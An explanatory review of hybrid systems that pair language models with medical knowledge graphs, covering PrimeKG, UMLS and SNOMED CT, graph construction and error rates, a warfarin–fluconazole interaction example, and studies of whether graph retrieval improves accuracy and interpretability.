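# Combining knowledge graphs with foundation models in medicine and science: how the systems are built, and whether they make answers interpretable and rules enforceable

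## What a knowledge graph adds to a foundation model, and what is claimed for it

Some AI systems for medicine and scientific research combine a foundation model with a knowledge graph. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks; in this field it is usually a language model, like those behind ChatGPT. A knowledge graph is a database of facts whose nodes are things such as drugs, genes and diseases and whose links are typed relations between them. Researchers call the combination hybrid or neurosymbolic AI. They claim that the graph lets people see why the system gave an answer and stops the model from contradicting known facts or breaking rules.

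### Triples, ontologies and three medical resources

Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple of subject, relation and object. *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (Sherafatmandjoo, Akbari and Rahmati, 2026), a survey of medical graphs, gives "drug, interacts with, drug" and "gene, translates to, protein" as typical patterns. Triples that share a node form a path, which can connect two nodes that no single triple links.

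Medical graphs usually rest on an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines which kinds of things and relations are allowed and what logical rules they follow. If the ontology lists fluconazole as a kind of azole antifungal, anything true of all azole antifungals is also true of fluconazole, and nobody has to enter it separately. An ontology can also exclude nonsensical triples. For example, if it says that only substances can inhibit, a triple in which a disease inhibits a drug is invalid.

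Hospitals, insurers and journals use different vocabularies. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) publishes, groups names that mean the same thing under one concept. Its 2026AA release contains about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 source vocabularies, or about five names per concept (NLM, 2026). A program can therefore match "heart attack" in one note and "myocardial infarction" in another to the same node. This matching is called entity linking, and every later step depends on it.

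SNOMED CT is a terminology for health records, with definitions that a program can process. Its maintainer, SNOMED International, keeps concepts, their descriptions and the relationships between them in separate tables (*SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition*, 2026). The definitions can be detailed. For example, SNOMED International's *2026 Early Visibility Release Notifications* (2026) describes a plan to give the concept "complication of pregnancy, childbirth and/or puerperium" and its subtypes the attribute "occurrence" with the value "pregnancy time period", so that their definitions specify when the disorder arises. The editors also plan to retire that broad concept in favour of clearer ones. A graph built on an older edition can therefore point to concepts that clinicians should no longer use.

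PrimeKG is the public knowledge graph that researchers in this field choose most readily. Chandak, Huang and Zitnik (2023, *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*) built it by merging 20 resources into 129,375 nodes of ten types and 4,050,249 links of 30 types. They chose one vocabulary for each type of node (for example, DrugBank identifiers for drugs and the MONDO ontology for diseases), converted every source to those identifiers, removed duplicates and kept the largest connected part.

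Chandak and colleagues had the most trouble with diseases, because the sources disagree about what counts as one. Clinicians have identified three subtypes of autism, while the UMLS describes 192, MONDO describes 37, and Orphanet, a database of rare diseases, has six entries. They eventually grouped 22,236 disease terms into 17,080 diseases.

PrimeKG's total size can be misleading, because only about 9,400 of its four million links record that a drug is indicated for a disease. Over a third record which tissues a protein is present in, and another third connect drugs with drugs.

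### A small graph about warfarin and fluconazole

Five triples from textbook pharmacology can show what a graph does. Warfarin is an anticoagulant that people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) take to prevent strokes. Fluconazole treats candidiasis, a yeast infection. CYP2C9 is a liver enzyme that breaks down several drugs. The last column gives the closest PrimeKG relation type, partly in Peixoto's wording from a catalogue of network data.

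| Subject | Relation | Object | Nearest type in PrimeKG |
|---|---|---|---|
| warfarin | prevents stroke in | atrial fibrillation | indication |
| fluconazole | treats | candidiasis | indication |
| fluconazole | inhibits | CYP2C9 | drug–protein |
| CYP2C9 | metabolises | warfarin | drug–protein |
| warfarin | can cause | bleeding | drug–phenotype |

Suppose a patient on warfarin develops candidiasis and a doctor considers fluconazole. No triple links the two drugs, but a path runs from fluconazole through CYP2C9 and warfarin to bleeding. The path explains the danger: fluconazole inhibits the enzyme CYP2C9, which then clears warfarin more slowly, so warfarin builds up in the blood and the risk of bleeding rises. But the graph lacks the middle of that explanation, because no triple states that warfarin builds up. A pharmacologist supplies this step from general knowledge, and a hybrid system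 has to get it from the model or an explicit rule.

Such a rule could read:

*takes(p, A) and prescribed(p, B) and inhibits(B, E) and metabolises(E, A) and can_cause(A, bleeding) → flag(p, B)*

Here *p* is a patient, *A* and *B* are drugs and *E* is an enzyme. The patient's record supplies the first two conditions, with warfarin as *A* and fluconazole as *B*, and the graph supplies the other three, with CYP2C9 as *E*. All five hold, so the program flags the prescription. The same rule applies to any other pair of drugs that fits the pattern. It ignores dose and duration, and a doctor may have good reason to give both drugs and monitor the patient's clotting, so a flag suits this case better than an outright block.

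The wording of the relations matters here. PrimeKG's links have no direction, and its drug–protein type covers a drug's targets, enzymes, carriers and transporters alike, so both middle triples would become the same kind of link. A path through them would show that the two drugs involve the same enzyme, but not that one drug slows the breakdown of the other, and the rule above could not run on it. PrimeKG's roughly 1.3 million direct drug–drug links could support an alert, but a single link between two drugs doesn't show the mechanism.

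### What the model already has, and how it receives the rest

A language model may well give the same warning without a graph. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights, and facts that recur in the training text can then be recovered from them. Facts that a model can produce this way, without being given a document or graph, are called parametric knowledge. No single weight holds the fact about CYP2C9, so a reader cannot look up where the warning came from, and a developer cannot simply correct one entry when the pharmacology changes.

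Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. A program fetches outside material relevant to the question and adds it to the model's input before the model answers. When the program uses a graph to find or organise the material, the method is called GraphRAG, though the term covers several designs. In a simple one, the program links "warfarin" and "fluconazole" in the question to their nodes in the graph, collects the triples around them, writes these out as text and adds them to the input. The model then processes the triples like any other text, and nothing in the procedure forces it to base its answer on them.

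### The advocates' case

These systems belong to a wider programme called neurosymbolic AI, which aims to combine methods that learn from data with methods that reason over explicit symbols and rules. The white paper *Neurosymbolic AI in Medicine* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Alam and colleagues, July 2026) argues for this combination because each approach is weak where the other is strong. Deep learning models don't explain their predictions, and nobody can verify in advance how they will perform in a new setting. Symbolic systems are transparent and verifiable, but they cost a lot to build and maintain, and they handle free text and images badly. A system that combines the two should be able to learn from messy data while people can still inspect and control it.

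Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues use chest X-rays as an example. A neural network learns from many images to recognise pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. It is paired with a rule that an enlarged heart and an obscured diaphragm together indicate effusion. A radiologist can compare the network's behaviour with the rule, check whether its good performance has a sound medical basis, and intervene where it does not. They think that reasoning at this level "may offer guarantees on safety requirements".

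Vidal, Chudasama and colleagues (2025) argue in *Integrating Knowledge Graphs with Symbolic AI*, a position paper built around lung cancer, that a knowledge graph brings scattered data together, captures the knowledge of a field and makes AI explainable through symbolic reasoning. Their framework, TrustKG, adds constraint validation, causal reasoning and communication suited to the user. They apply it to two tasks: predicting missing links in medical data, and estimating what would have happened under a different treatment or habit. Vidal's keynote abstract, *Integrating Semantics with Symbolic AI*, makes the strongest claim about enforcing rules, crediting such designs with "ensuring compliance with medical protocols".

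Chudasama, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe TrustKG in more detail in a companion paper, *Toward Interpretable Hybrid AI*. They start from the premise that oncologists must understand the rationale for a recommendation to validate it and adjust it to the patient, and that the system must take in new protocols as they appear. TrustKG encodes clinical protocols as conditions on the graph. For example, one protocol advises against the drug nivolumab for patients whose tumours carry an EGFR mutation, and a validator tests each patient's data against it and returns pass or fail. The interface shows the rules that the system has mined from the data, each with a confidence score and a version in ordinary language, and links them to scientific publications.

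Sherafatmandjoo and colleagues describe systems in which the knowledge graph supplies facts and structure, and the language model interprets the user's question and puts the findings into words. They expect this to reduce invented statements and improve explanations.

The white paper's evidence on these points is broad but shallow. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues review 19 systems, few of which involve a large language model, and many of the results concern accuracy. In cancer trials, for example, a commercial system that matches health records to eligibility rules correctly identified 24 to 50 per cent more potentially eligible patients than standard screening did. That is a useful gain, but it does not show whether anyone understood the system's reasons better. The paper also leaves open whether a language model with a graph attached for retrieval counts as neurosymbolic. If it does not, the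 arguments based on transparent rules apply to it only in part.

For the drug interaction, they claim only that "the reasoning chain can in principle be audited", challenged and explained to a clinician. They add that biomedical graphs are always incomplete, and that a link missing from the graph cannot support any explanation. *Integrating Knowledge Graphs with Symbolic AI* also lists gaps in coverage among the current limits, along with the need for better usability and assessment of impact. The main doubt about hybrids is that a strong model may already have learned the facts in the graph and may answer without using it. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) argue the first point about PrimeKG in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*.

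### Splitting the claims into parts that one can test

"Interpretable" covers at least three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

Traceability means that a reader can find the source of each statement in an answer. Testing it means finding the triple behind each statement and then the triple's provenance, the record of where the fact came from. The second step often fails. Chandak and colleagues describe three fields for each link in PrimeKG: the relation and the two nodes it joins. None of them names the database or publication that supports the link, so a reader who traces a warning about warfarin to PrimeKG then has to search its 20 underlying resources for the source. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues recommend attaching the published evidence to every link and telling the user whether a conclusion rests on established knowledge, weak evidence or no evidence.

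Faithfulness means that the displayed evidence or path actually determined the answer. For example, a system might warn against fluconazole and display the path through CYP2C9. One test is to delete the triple "fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9" and ask again. If the warning disappears, the triple mattered. If it stays, the model can evidently reach the warning from parametric knowledge, and the displayed path may not have determined the original answer. The deletion alone cannot prove this, since the model may have used the triple while it was there. Replacing the triple with a false one gives a clearer result, because the graph and the model's training then support different answers. *GRACE* (2026), a set of test questions, applies this principle by changing only the graph while keeping the question and answer options fixed.

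Whether a traceable, faithful path is useful depends on what the reader does with it. A pharmacist may already know the CYP2C9 mechanism and want the size of the effect, which the five triples do not contain, and a patient may not know what an enzyme is. A neat path can also make a wrong answer more convincing. For Chudasama and colleagues, oncologists need explanations to catch and correct errors, and only a study with people can show whether the explanations help them do so more often.

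The claim about enforcement also covers two kinds of constraint, soft and hard. A soft constraint makes a violation less likely but doesn't exclude it. Putting triples in the model's input is a soft constraint, and so is training on a graph that encodes the rules. In part of TrustKG, for example, the validator's verdicts are exact, but a program uses them to rewrite the graph on which another model trains, and that model then ranks valid links higher. Chudasama and colleagues tried this on a synthetic lung cancer graph with four rules. With a hard constraint, a program applies a rule and blocks every violation it recognises, however the model arrived at its output.

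Either kind of constraint can apply to facts or to rules. If the model writes that CYP2C9 plays no part in clearing warfarin, it contradicts a triple in the graph, and a constraint on facts should catch the error. But suppose the model recommends continuing warfarin for atrial fibrillation and starting fluconazole for candidiasis. Each recommendation agrees with the graph, so both pass a fact check, and only the interaction rule detects the problem with combining the two drugs.

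Even a hard constraint depends on what the graph contains. The program rejects a proposed answer when the graph, the patient's data and the answer together imply that a rule is broken. An accepted answer may still be unsafe, because the graph or the patient's data may lack the fact that would reveal a violation. If the triple "fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9" is missing, for example, the program passes the prescription without a warning. It does the same if the doctor writes the brand name Diflucan and entity linking fails to match it to fluconazole.

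Checking facts against a graph is also difficult because graphs mostly record what is true. Only two of PrimeKG's 30 relation types record absences, one for symptoms that a disease lacks and one for proteins that a tissue does not express. When the model asserts something that is not in the graph, the program usually cannot determine whether the statement is false or true but missing. The program's designer has to decide whether to reject such statements, and lose correct answers, or to let them through.

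## Choosing or building the graph, and measuring its errors

How often a graph omits a true fact or includes a false one depends largely on where its triples came from. Experts may have written them, or they may come from merged databases or from a language model that extracted them from text. Graphs often mix these sources. PrimeKG merges databases that experts curate, and the extracted graphs described below take vocabulary from the UMLS or from MeSH, the subject headings that the NLM uses to index medical papers.

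### Curating, merging and extracting

Curation is slow and expensive. In *Can LLMs Support Medical Knowledge Imputation?*, Yao, Sannabhadti and colleagues (2025) say that review by clinicians is often too expensive to do on a large scale. Curated knowledge can also be sparse. The researchers found 14,850 treatment links in the UMLS for 8,542 drugs and 119,458 diseases, or about one link for every eight diseases. Some of those diseases are presumably narrow subtypes whose treatments a program could find through a broader term, but that can't explain the whole gap.

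Merging takes less work because curators have already done the medical part, leaving only the identifiers to match. It can also produce very large graphs. The Clinical Knowledge Graph, which *Knowledge Graphs for drug repurposing* reviews, combines 26 databases and nine ontologies into 16 million nodes and over 220 million links.

Translating a graph's terms into another set of codes can add links without adding evidence. Yao and colleagues drew on four sources containing about 47,000 treatment links in total, translated the drugs and diseases into standard codes that hospitals use, and ended up with 105,290 links. When one disease concept matches several codes, a single fact becomes several links, and a matching error spreads to all of them. A merge must also keep similar relations separate. *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*, a study of possible Alzheimer's drugs, uses PrimeKG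 partly because it separates indications, contraindications and off-label uses. If a merge reduced all three to "drug–disease", a drug that patients must avoid would look the same as a treatment.

Extraction can draw on text that no curator has processed. *GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) built a diabetes graph from 350,000 abstracts using a model of only 80 million parameters, with help from a larger one. *An evidence-weighted knowledge framework with path-aware reasoning for personalized lifestyle management* (Kang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the large language model DeepSeek V3.2-Exp to extract links between lifestyle and chronic disease from 170,268 abstracts.

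| | Expert curation | Merging databases | Extraction by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High, mostly experts' time | Moderate, mostly matching identifiers | Low per triple, but checking still needs experts |
| Coverage | Good where editors have worked | Everything in the sources, with their shared gaps | Whatever the chosen texts state |
| Errors | Probably fewest | Errors in the sources plus wrong matches | About 9% of triples after checking, in Kang and colleagues' sample |
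| Updating | New editions | Someone must repeat the merge | Quick to rerun, but each run can give different triples |

### Building a graph step by step

Construction starts with a schema, which lists the permitted kinds of things and relations. Kang and colleagues defined 13 kinds of things, such as nutrients, sleep behaviours and diseases, and 14 relations, such as "reduces risk of". The 13 kinds don't include dose or duration, so the graph records that a finding was about thirty minutes of walking only if the model puts the duration in the activity's name. The vaguest relation, "associated with", was the most common, at 24 per cent of all triples.

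For extraction, the model received the schema, instructions and examples along with each abstract. A second model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, then checked whether the output contained at least three triples, whether the types fitted the schema and whether the abstract supported each triple. If it found an error, the program prompted the first model again with instructions for that type of error. The minimum of three seems risky to me only because the model may pad its output when an abstract has a single finding.

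Belova and colleagues restricted the large language model's output more tightly. Their model, GraphMERT, is an encoder, which fills in masked words instead of writing text. It is trained on passages of 128 tokens (words or parts of words), with seven empty slots attached to each token. A program fills some of the slots with the objects of UMLS triples that suit the passage, and GraphMERT learns to predict masked words and masked slots. To extract a new triple, the program supplies a passage, a subject and a relation, and GraphMERT returns the 20 most likely tokens for the object. A larger language model, Qwen3-32B, assembles these into a phrase, and the program discards any phrase that uses other tokens.

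Another filter then keeps only triples whose meaning is close enough to that of the passage. It cut about 1.54 million candidates to 138,201, so the graph's content depends heavily on the threshold the developers set. Removing duplicates left 109,293 triples.

Entity linking is a weak point. Belova and colleagues matched only about 48 per cent of 117,317 extracted subjects to a UMLS concept. Kang and colleagues aligned their entities with MeSH, but their finished graph still has 155,986 entities for 201,969 triples. Many entities therefore appear in only one or two facts, and some may be variant names for the same thing. Removing duplicates by exact spelling, as Belova and colleagues did for their comparison graph, would leave "diabetes" and "diabetes mellitus" as separate nodes. Matching too loosely merges diseases that doctors treat differently.

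For provenance, GraphMERT's triples lead back to the passage they came from, and those of Kang and colleagues to PubMed records. Kang and colleagues also give each study a weight *w* according to its design, such as 0.90 for a randomised trial and 0.45 for a cross-sectional study, which observes people at one point in time. They combine the studies behind a triple as follows:

*confidence = 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂) … (1 − wₙ)*

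Four cross-sectional studies get a combined score of 1 − 0.55⁴, or about 0.91, slightly more than one randomised trial. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that weaker evidence can outrank a good trial in this way. The formula treats the studies as independent, though they may share the same bias. A study that found no effect also does not lower the score.

Experts can review only a small part of a graph this size. They could start with low-confidence triples and any triple that a safety rule uses. In a sample that Kang and colleagues checked, 16.1 per cent of triples with confidence below 0.6 were wrong, compared with 5.6 per cent of those above 0.8. Triples below 0.6 made up a fifth of the triples and accounted for over a third of the errors.

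Finally, the graph needs a version number and a record of the source editions, the model and the prompts. Rerunning an extraction can change the graph even if the literature stays the same. Belova and colleagues noticed that changing one example in a prompt significantly changed how many entities the model found. Merged graphs need the same records, since papers that use PrimeKG differ on whether it has 29, 30 or 33 relation types.

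### How accurate the extracted graphs are

Kang and colleagues had three experts annotate 200 randomly chosen abstracts, which gave 619 reference triples. The model extracted 631 triples, of which 557 were correct, and missed 62 of the reference triples. Its precision, the share of extracted triples that are correct, was 88.2 per cent, and its recall, the share of reference triples that it found, was 90.0 per cent.

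The verifier raised these figures to 91.1 and 92.9 per cent. It flagged only 32 of the 74 wrong triples, and the correction step repaired 29 of those. It also flagged 11 correct triples, and the correction step made all of them wrong. This left 56 wrong triples, about a fifth of which the checking process had created. If the same error rate holds throughout the graph, about 18,000 of its triples are wrong.

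Recall takes more work to measure than precision, because someone has to search the whole text for facts that the model missed. *MEDAKA* (2025), which describes a graph extracted from drug leaflets, reports that people checked 3,549 relations from 100 leaflets but looked for omissions in only ten. It also reports that a language model's judgements agreed closely with the human ones, and suggests using language models as judges for large-scale checks.

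GraphMERT's results are a reason for caution about that, because language models produced all its quality scores. One score is the share of triples that a judge model considers well formed and supported by their source passage. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, GraphMERT scored 69.8 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for a graph that Qwen3-32B had extracted by itself and 79.4 per cent for Grok 4 Fast, a much larger model. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, GraphMERT scored higher than Grok, at 79.7 per cent to 73.3.

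A second score measures only whether triples are valid, as judged by a language model. Belova and colleagues applied it to the UMLS triples from which GraphMERT had learned. Qwen3-32B accepted 53.4 per cent, rejected 34.7 per cent and marked most of the rest "maybe", while Gemini accepted 82.5 per cent. Experts curated these triples, so Qwen3-32B's rejection rate does not measure their error rate in any usual sense. The scores may still show that GraphMERT's graph is better than the Qwen3-32B graph, since both judges rated it higher. But they give little support to the paper's broader advice to avoid using graphs generated by large language models in medicine, especially as human annotators accepted 88 per cent of the triples that Kang and colleagues extracted with such a model.

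In one malformed triple, the Qwen3-32B graph gives "urban area" as the finding site of diabetes, because the model treated "finding site", an anatomical term, as a geographical one. GraphMERT's errors include cut-off words and overstated causal claims, such as listing diabetes as a cause of tuberculosis when it only raises the risk.

Belova and colleagues also used the graphs to answer 69 diabetes questions. Accuracy was 59.4 per cent with GraphMERT's graph and 50.2 per cent with the Qwen3-32B graph, a difference of about six questions. They had chosen the filter thresholds based on results from this same test. At other settings, the difference ranged from 3.4 points in favour of the Qwen3-32B graph to 9.0 points in favour of GraphMERT's.

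Asking a model for missing facts without giving it any text is even riskier. Yao and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, for the drugs that treat 30 diseases, using three different prompts. With the best prompt, over 90 per cent of answers included at least one drug from the reference graph, but no combination of model and prompt found more than 8.4 per cent of the drugs listed there.

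That figure is low partly because of the reference, which must list dozens of drugs for a typical disease if even answers with a correct drug score so low. The agreement between models is more worrying. Under the most detailed prompt, two models' lists had an overlap score of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, but no model's list scored as high as 0.03 against the reference. A developer who accepts a triple because several models propose it may therefore be accepting a mistake the models share. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may recall more.

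### What a triple leaves out

Even a correctly extracted triple can mislead, because it records only two things and the relation between them. Kang and colleagues found that many of their wrong triples left out a condition stated in the text, such as the population that a finding applied to. Dose and time are lost just as easily. For example, "Fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9" is the same triple whether the source describes a single tablet or a two-week course.

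The problem is worst in patients' notes. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) gives the example of a note saying that the patient denies chest pain, that a sister had a heart attack at 45, and that the doctor will consider a statin if the patient's lipids stay high. A careless extraction wrongly records that the patient has chest pain, has had a heart attack and takes a statin.

*Beyond Negation Detection* (2025) sorts such mentions into six classes: present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, and belonging to someone else. Stinard's system, EpiKG, uses seven similar labels, including a separate one for past conditions, and stores the label on each link. "Patient denies chest pain" becomes a link marked "absent", which a program looking for current symptoms can skip.

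Extra nodes can serve some of the same purposes. *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents* (2024) describes a graph in which the patient has a link to "both parents", and the parents have a link to "stroke", so the stroke is attributed to the parents and not the patient. Developers can also make a prescription a node, with links to the drug, the dose and the dates, though this makes paths longer and queries more complicated.

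Keeping the labels is not enough if retrieval ignores them. Stinard tested this with 400 questions about 43 patients in MIMIC-IV, a collection of anonymised hospital records, using Claude Opus 4.6 to answer:

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No patient record | 21.8% |
| Passages from the notes | 52.0% |
| Graph and notes, without labels | 50.0% |
| Graph and notes, with labels | 46.2% |
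| The same, with retrieval suited to the type of question | 60.2% |

The small drop from adding labels could be chance, but the effect varied widely by type of question. Labels raised scores on negation questions by 22.7 points and lowered them on questions about the order of events by 45. The gain came when the program also chose links to suit the question, for example by fetching only past conditions for a question about medical history.

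These percentages are rough. A program scored the answers by matching keywords, and it agreed with a physician only 54 per cent of the time. Stinard, who built the system and the test, found that 56 per cent of the automatically generated reference answers he audited were defective. A common cause was that the software treated "history of" heart failure as a resolved condition, although doctors usually mean that it is chronic. Eight reference answers wrongly attributed a relative's disease to the patient, which is the error the test was meant to detect.

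Two outside physicians compared answers to 50 of the questions without knowing which system had produced them. Both accepted 23 answers from the full system and 12 from the model without any record. This comparison supports giving the model the patient's data, but it can't show how much the labels contributed.

### How errors add up along a path

A path is correct only if every link in it is correct. The path from fluconazole through CYP2C9 and warfarin to bleeding has three links. If each link in a graph is correct with probability 0.95 and the errors are independent, a three-link path is correct with probability 0.95³, or 0.857, so about one path in seven contains an error. At the 91.1 per cent precision that Kang and colleagues measured, the probability falls to 0.756, and about one path in four contains an error.

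Errors are rarely independent, since one bad match in entity linking can make several links wrong. If 95 per cent of links are correct, the share of three-link paths that are fully correct could be anywhere from 85 per cent, if no path has more than one error, to 95 per cent, if every path with an error has all three links wrong. Searching for paths can make this worse, because any path the program finds between two unrelated things must either contain an error or fail to show a relationship.

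A score for a whole path may not reflect how many links the path has. Kang and colleagues rank paths by the geometric mean of their links' confidence, so a path of three links at 0.95 each scores 0.95, the same as a single link at 0.95. The score is useful for ranking, but it isn't the probability that the path is correct.

A missing link removes every path that depends on it. Without "fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9", the graph loses the path to bleeding and the paths from fluconazole to every other drug that CYP2C9 breaks down. A missing link is also harder for a reviewer to notice than a wrong one, because there is nothing to inspect. The system may still return other paths. For 81 of the 521 test questions that Kang and colleagues used, the graph lacked the relation behind the reference answer, and the program returned paths through other relations instead. Every link in such a path may be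 true even though the path doesn't support the answer.

### Old facts, uneven coverage and corrupted sources

Facts also go out of date. Kang and colleagues published their graph in September 2026, but it covers literature only through December 2024. EpiKG therefore records both when a fact held and when someone recorded it. With both dates, a hospital can retire an old recommendation and still reconstruct what the graph contained when a doctor relied on it.

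The total number of triples does not show how unevenly a graph covers its subject. *BioMedKG* describes PrimeKG as rich in clinical descriptions of diseases but poor in context for genes and proteins, and adds molecular sequences and text to fill the gap. Belova and colleagues left out papers that were not in English. Diseases and populations that researchers seldom study produce fewer triples, and a confidence formula that gives higher scores to triples supported by more papers ranks those triples lower. A user who finds no link in the graph cannot tell whether researchers found no effect or never studied the question.

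Thin coverage may also affect answers. For 36 questions, Kang and colleagues' graph offered only one candidate path, and accuracy on those questions was 66.7 per cent. Ordinary document retrieval achieved 73.3 per cent, but that figure covers all 521 questions in the test, and the 36 may simply have been harder.

Sources can also be fraudulent or deliberately altered. Extraction then works as designed and still produces a false triple. A verifier that compares the triple with its source will accept it, and the provenance will lead to a real document. Several copies of the same false claim can raise the triple's confidence score. Developers can reduce the risk by restricting which sources they admit, following retractions, and requiring independent evidence for triples that could change a patient's treatment. Provenance also lets them find and remove everything that came from a bad source.

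## Retrieving graph facts for the model, and when this improves accuracy

A graph such as PrimeKG holds millions of triples, but a language model can take in only a small selection of them with each question. A retrieval program makes this selection by linking the question to nodes in the graph, fetching triples and ranking them. It then passes the best ones to the model as text. A mistake at any of these steps can leave the model with irrelevant facts or none.

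### From a question to an answer

Suppose a doctor writes, "My patient takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation and has developed candidiasis. Can I prescribe fluconazole?" The program first has to match the two drugs and the two conditions to their nodes in the graph. This is easy here because the doctor uses the same names as the graph, but patients often use different words. *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a graph about recovery from surgery at the Mayo Clinic. The program could not match "can I have a bath?" to the node for shower restrictions, or "my scar is itchy" to the node for wound pruritus.

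A common remedy is vector search. A model converts every name into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that names with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the program picks the node whose embedding is closest to the phrase's. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found this step essential when they had a language model write queries for PrimeKG. At first the model made up node names, and no query returned anything. After they added vector search and showed the model examples of which way the links point, 82 per cent of its queries returned something.

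The simplest way to fetch triples is neighbourhood expansion, which collects every triple that contains one of the linked nodes. In the small warfarin graph, one step outwards from the two drugs collects all five triples. In a real graph, it collects far too many. A node in PrimeKG has about 63 links on average. If every node had that many, two steps could bring in some 4,000 links and three steps about 250,000, and getting from fluconazole to bleeding takes three. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru expanded the neighbourhoods of the most connected nodes without a limit, their database produced millions of rows. They then capped the number of links per node, which keeps the selection small but may discard a relevant link.

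Alternatively, the program can send the database a precise query. In Cypher, a widely used query language for graphs, a query about the two drugs could read:

`MATCH (a {name: "fluconazole"})-[:INHIBITS]->(e)-[:METABOLISES]->(b {name: "warfarin"}) RETURN e`

The database looks for anything that fluconazole inhibits and that metabolises warfarin, and returns CYP2C9. If an arrow in the query points the wrong way, the database returns nothing. A developer can write such queries in advance for the types of question users are likely to ask. For other questions, a language model has to write them on the spot, and some models do this badly. Song, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Graph retrieval augmented large language models*, had eight models write Cypher queries to diagnose rare genetic diseases. Gemini-pro, an early Google model, could hardly write a valid query. On one set of open questions, its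 accuracy fell from 25.2 per cent without the graph to 1.2 per cent with it.

Developers can also query other people's databases instead of keeping their own graph. *Federated Knowledge Retrieval Elevates Large Language Model Performance on Biomedical Benchmarks* (Joy and Su, 2025) does this with a system called BTE-RAG. Joy and Su present it as a step beyond KG-RAG, an earlier system that mainly suited questions about diseases because it used disease embeddings from a large biomedical graph called SPOKE. BTE-RAG queries BioThings Explorer, a service that draws on 61 biomedical databases and returns triples with the name of each one's source database. This extends the system to genes, metabolites and biological processes. The triples are as current as the databases, but Joy and Su acknowledge that they are only as reliable as the weakest database.

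A query or expansion usually returns more than the model needs, so the program ranks the results. BTE-RAG writes each triple as a sentence, compares its embedding with the question's, and can drop the least similar sentences. Joy and Su found that the right cut-off depends on the question. Keeping only the top tenth of the sentences preserved most of the benefit of retrieval when they asked which metabolite a drug affects, but removing more than 40 per cent eliminated it when they asked which drug treats a disease through a given biological process.

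A program that ranks triples by similarity to the question could easily keep a less useful triple and drop a more useful one. "Fluconazole treats candidiasis" shares two terms with the doctor's question and "CYP2C9 metabolises warfarin" shares only one, but the second triple is the one that helps to explain the danger.

DR.KNOWS instead uses a neural network to rank whole paths. The system suggests diagnoses from hospital doctors' daily notes (Gao, 2025, *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction*). A program first picks out the UMLS concepts in a note, such as fever, cough and sepsis, and collects their neighbours in the graph. The network scores each path by how well it fits both the note's text and the list of concepts. A second step starts from the nodes at the end of the best paths and, in Gao's example, leads to "pneumonia and influenza"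 and "respiratory distress syndrome". The program then gives the best paths to a language model, which writes the diagnoses.

Gao's team also pruned the graph before ranking the paths. Of the 270 relation types in the UMLS, a physician kept the 107 most relevant to diagnosis, such as "causative agent of". The program gives little weight to concepts that seldom lead to a disease, such as "recent". These choices are easy to inspect. A doctor can also read the path that DR.KNOWS selected and judge whether it makes medical sense, but cannot easily see why it outranked the others, because the ranking depends on the network's learned weights.

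When the program writes the selected triples as text, it should keep the direction and type of each link. A model given only "fluconazole, CYP2C9, drug–protein" has to infer how the drug and protein are related from what it learned in training.

### Gains over a model working alone

Several teams have measured large improvements from this kind of retrieval. Joy and Su tested BTE-RAG on questions drawn from DrugMechDB, a database in which experts have recorded, step by step, how drugs work. For each of 798 drug-disease pairs, they asked which gene plays the most important part in the drug's effect on the disease. BTE-RAG raised accuracy from 51.0 to 75.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini and from 69.8 to 78.6 per cent for the larger GPT-4o.

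The retrieved sentences corrected 245 of GPT-4o mini's wrong answers, but the net gain was only about 198, so they must also have made roughly 50 right answers wrong. The same arithmetic gives a similar number for GPT-4o. For the other two types of question, Joy and Su measured how close each answer was in meaning to the reference. When GPT-4o was given only the most relevant sentences, its near-perfect answers about metabolites rose from 30 to 53 out of 201. Those about drugs and biological processes rose from 129 to 144 out of 842.

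These questions suit the method. The researchers had already labelled the drugs, diseases and processes with the right identifiers, so entity linking could not fail. A program can also largely answer the gene question by listing the genes linked to the drug and the disease, as BTE-RAG did. A doctor's question about a particular patient rarely has these advantages.

Song and colleagues report an even larger gain for rare genetic diseases that affect the face. They built a graph of 6,143 nodes from 509 publications, linking facial features, genes, mutations, diseases and individual patients. They described a patient's age, sex, ethnicity, mutation and facial features to a model and asked for the diagnosis. In one question, the patient is a five-year-old girl with a mutation in the gene CHD7, a thin upper lip and protruding ears, and the answer is CHARGE syndrome.

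One study tested two kinds of retrieval. In the first, a language model wrote Cypher queries. In the second, a program compared an embedding of the patient's details with the nodes of the graph and retrieved the closest ones along with their neighbours. The second worked better for most models. On open questions about 100 published cases, it raised average accuracy across the eight models from 54.6 to 87.7 per cent. But the graph already contained those cases, so the program could in principle retrieve the same patient the question was about.

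A second set of 100 cases, from an expert database called GMDB, is a fairer test because the graph did not include them. With retrieval, average accuracy on open questions rose from 41.8 to 63.6 per cent, and GPT-4o's rose from 48.0 to 71.6. Given four diagnoses to choose from, GPT-4o improved only from 89.2 to 92.8 per cent. Song and colleagues suggest that GMDB holds private data that seldom appeared in the models' training, which would explain why retrieval helped so much. The models were all from about 2024 or earlier, though, and newer ones may diagnose more of these diseases correctly without retrieval.

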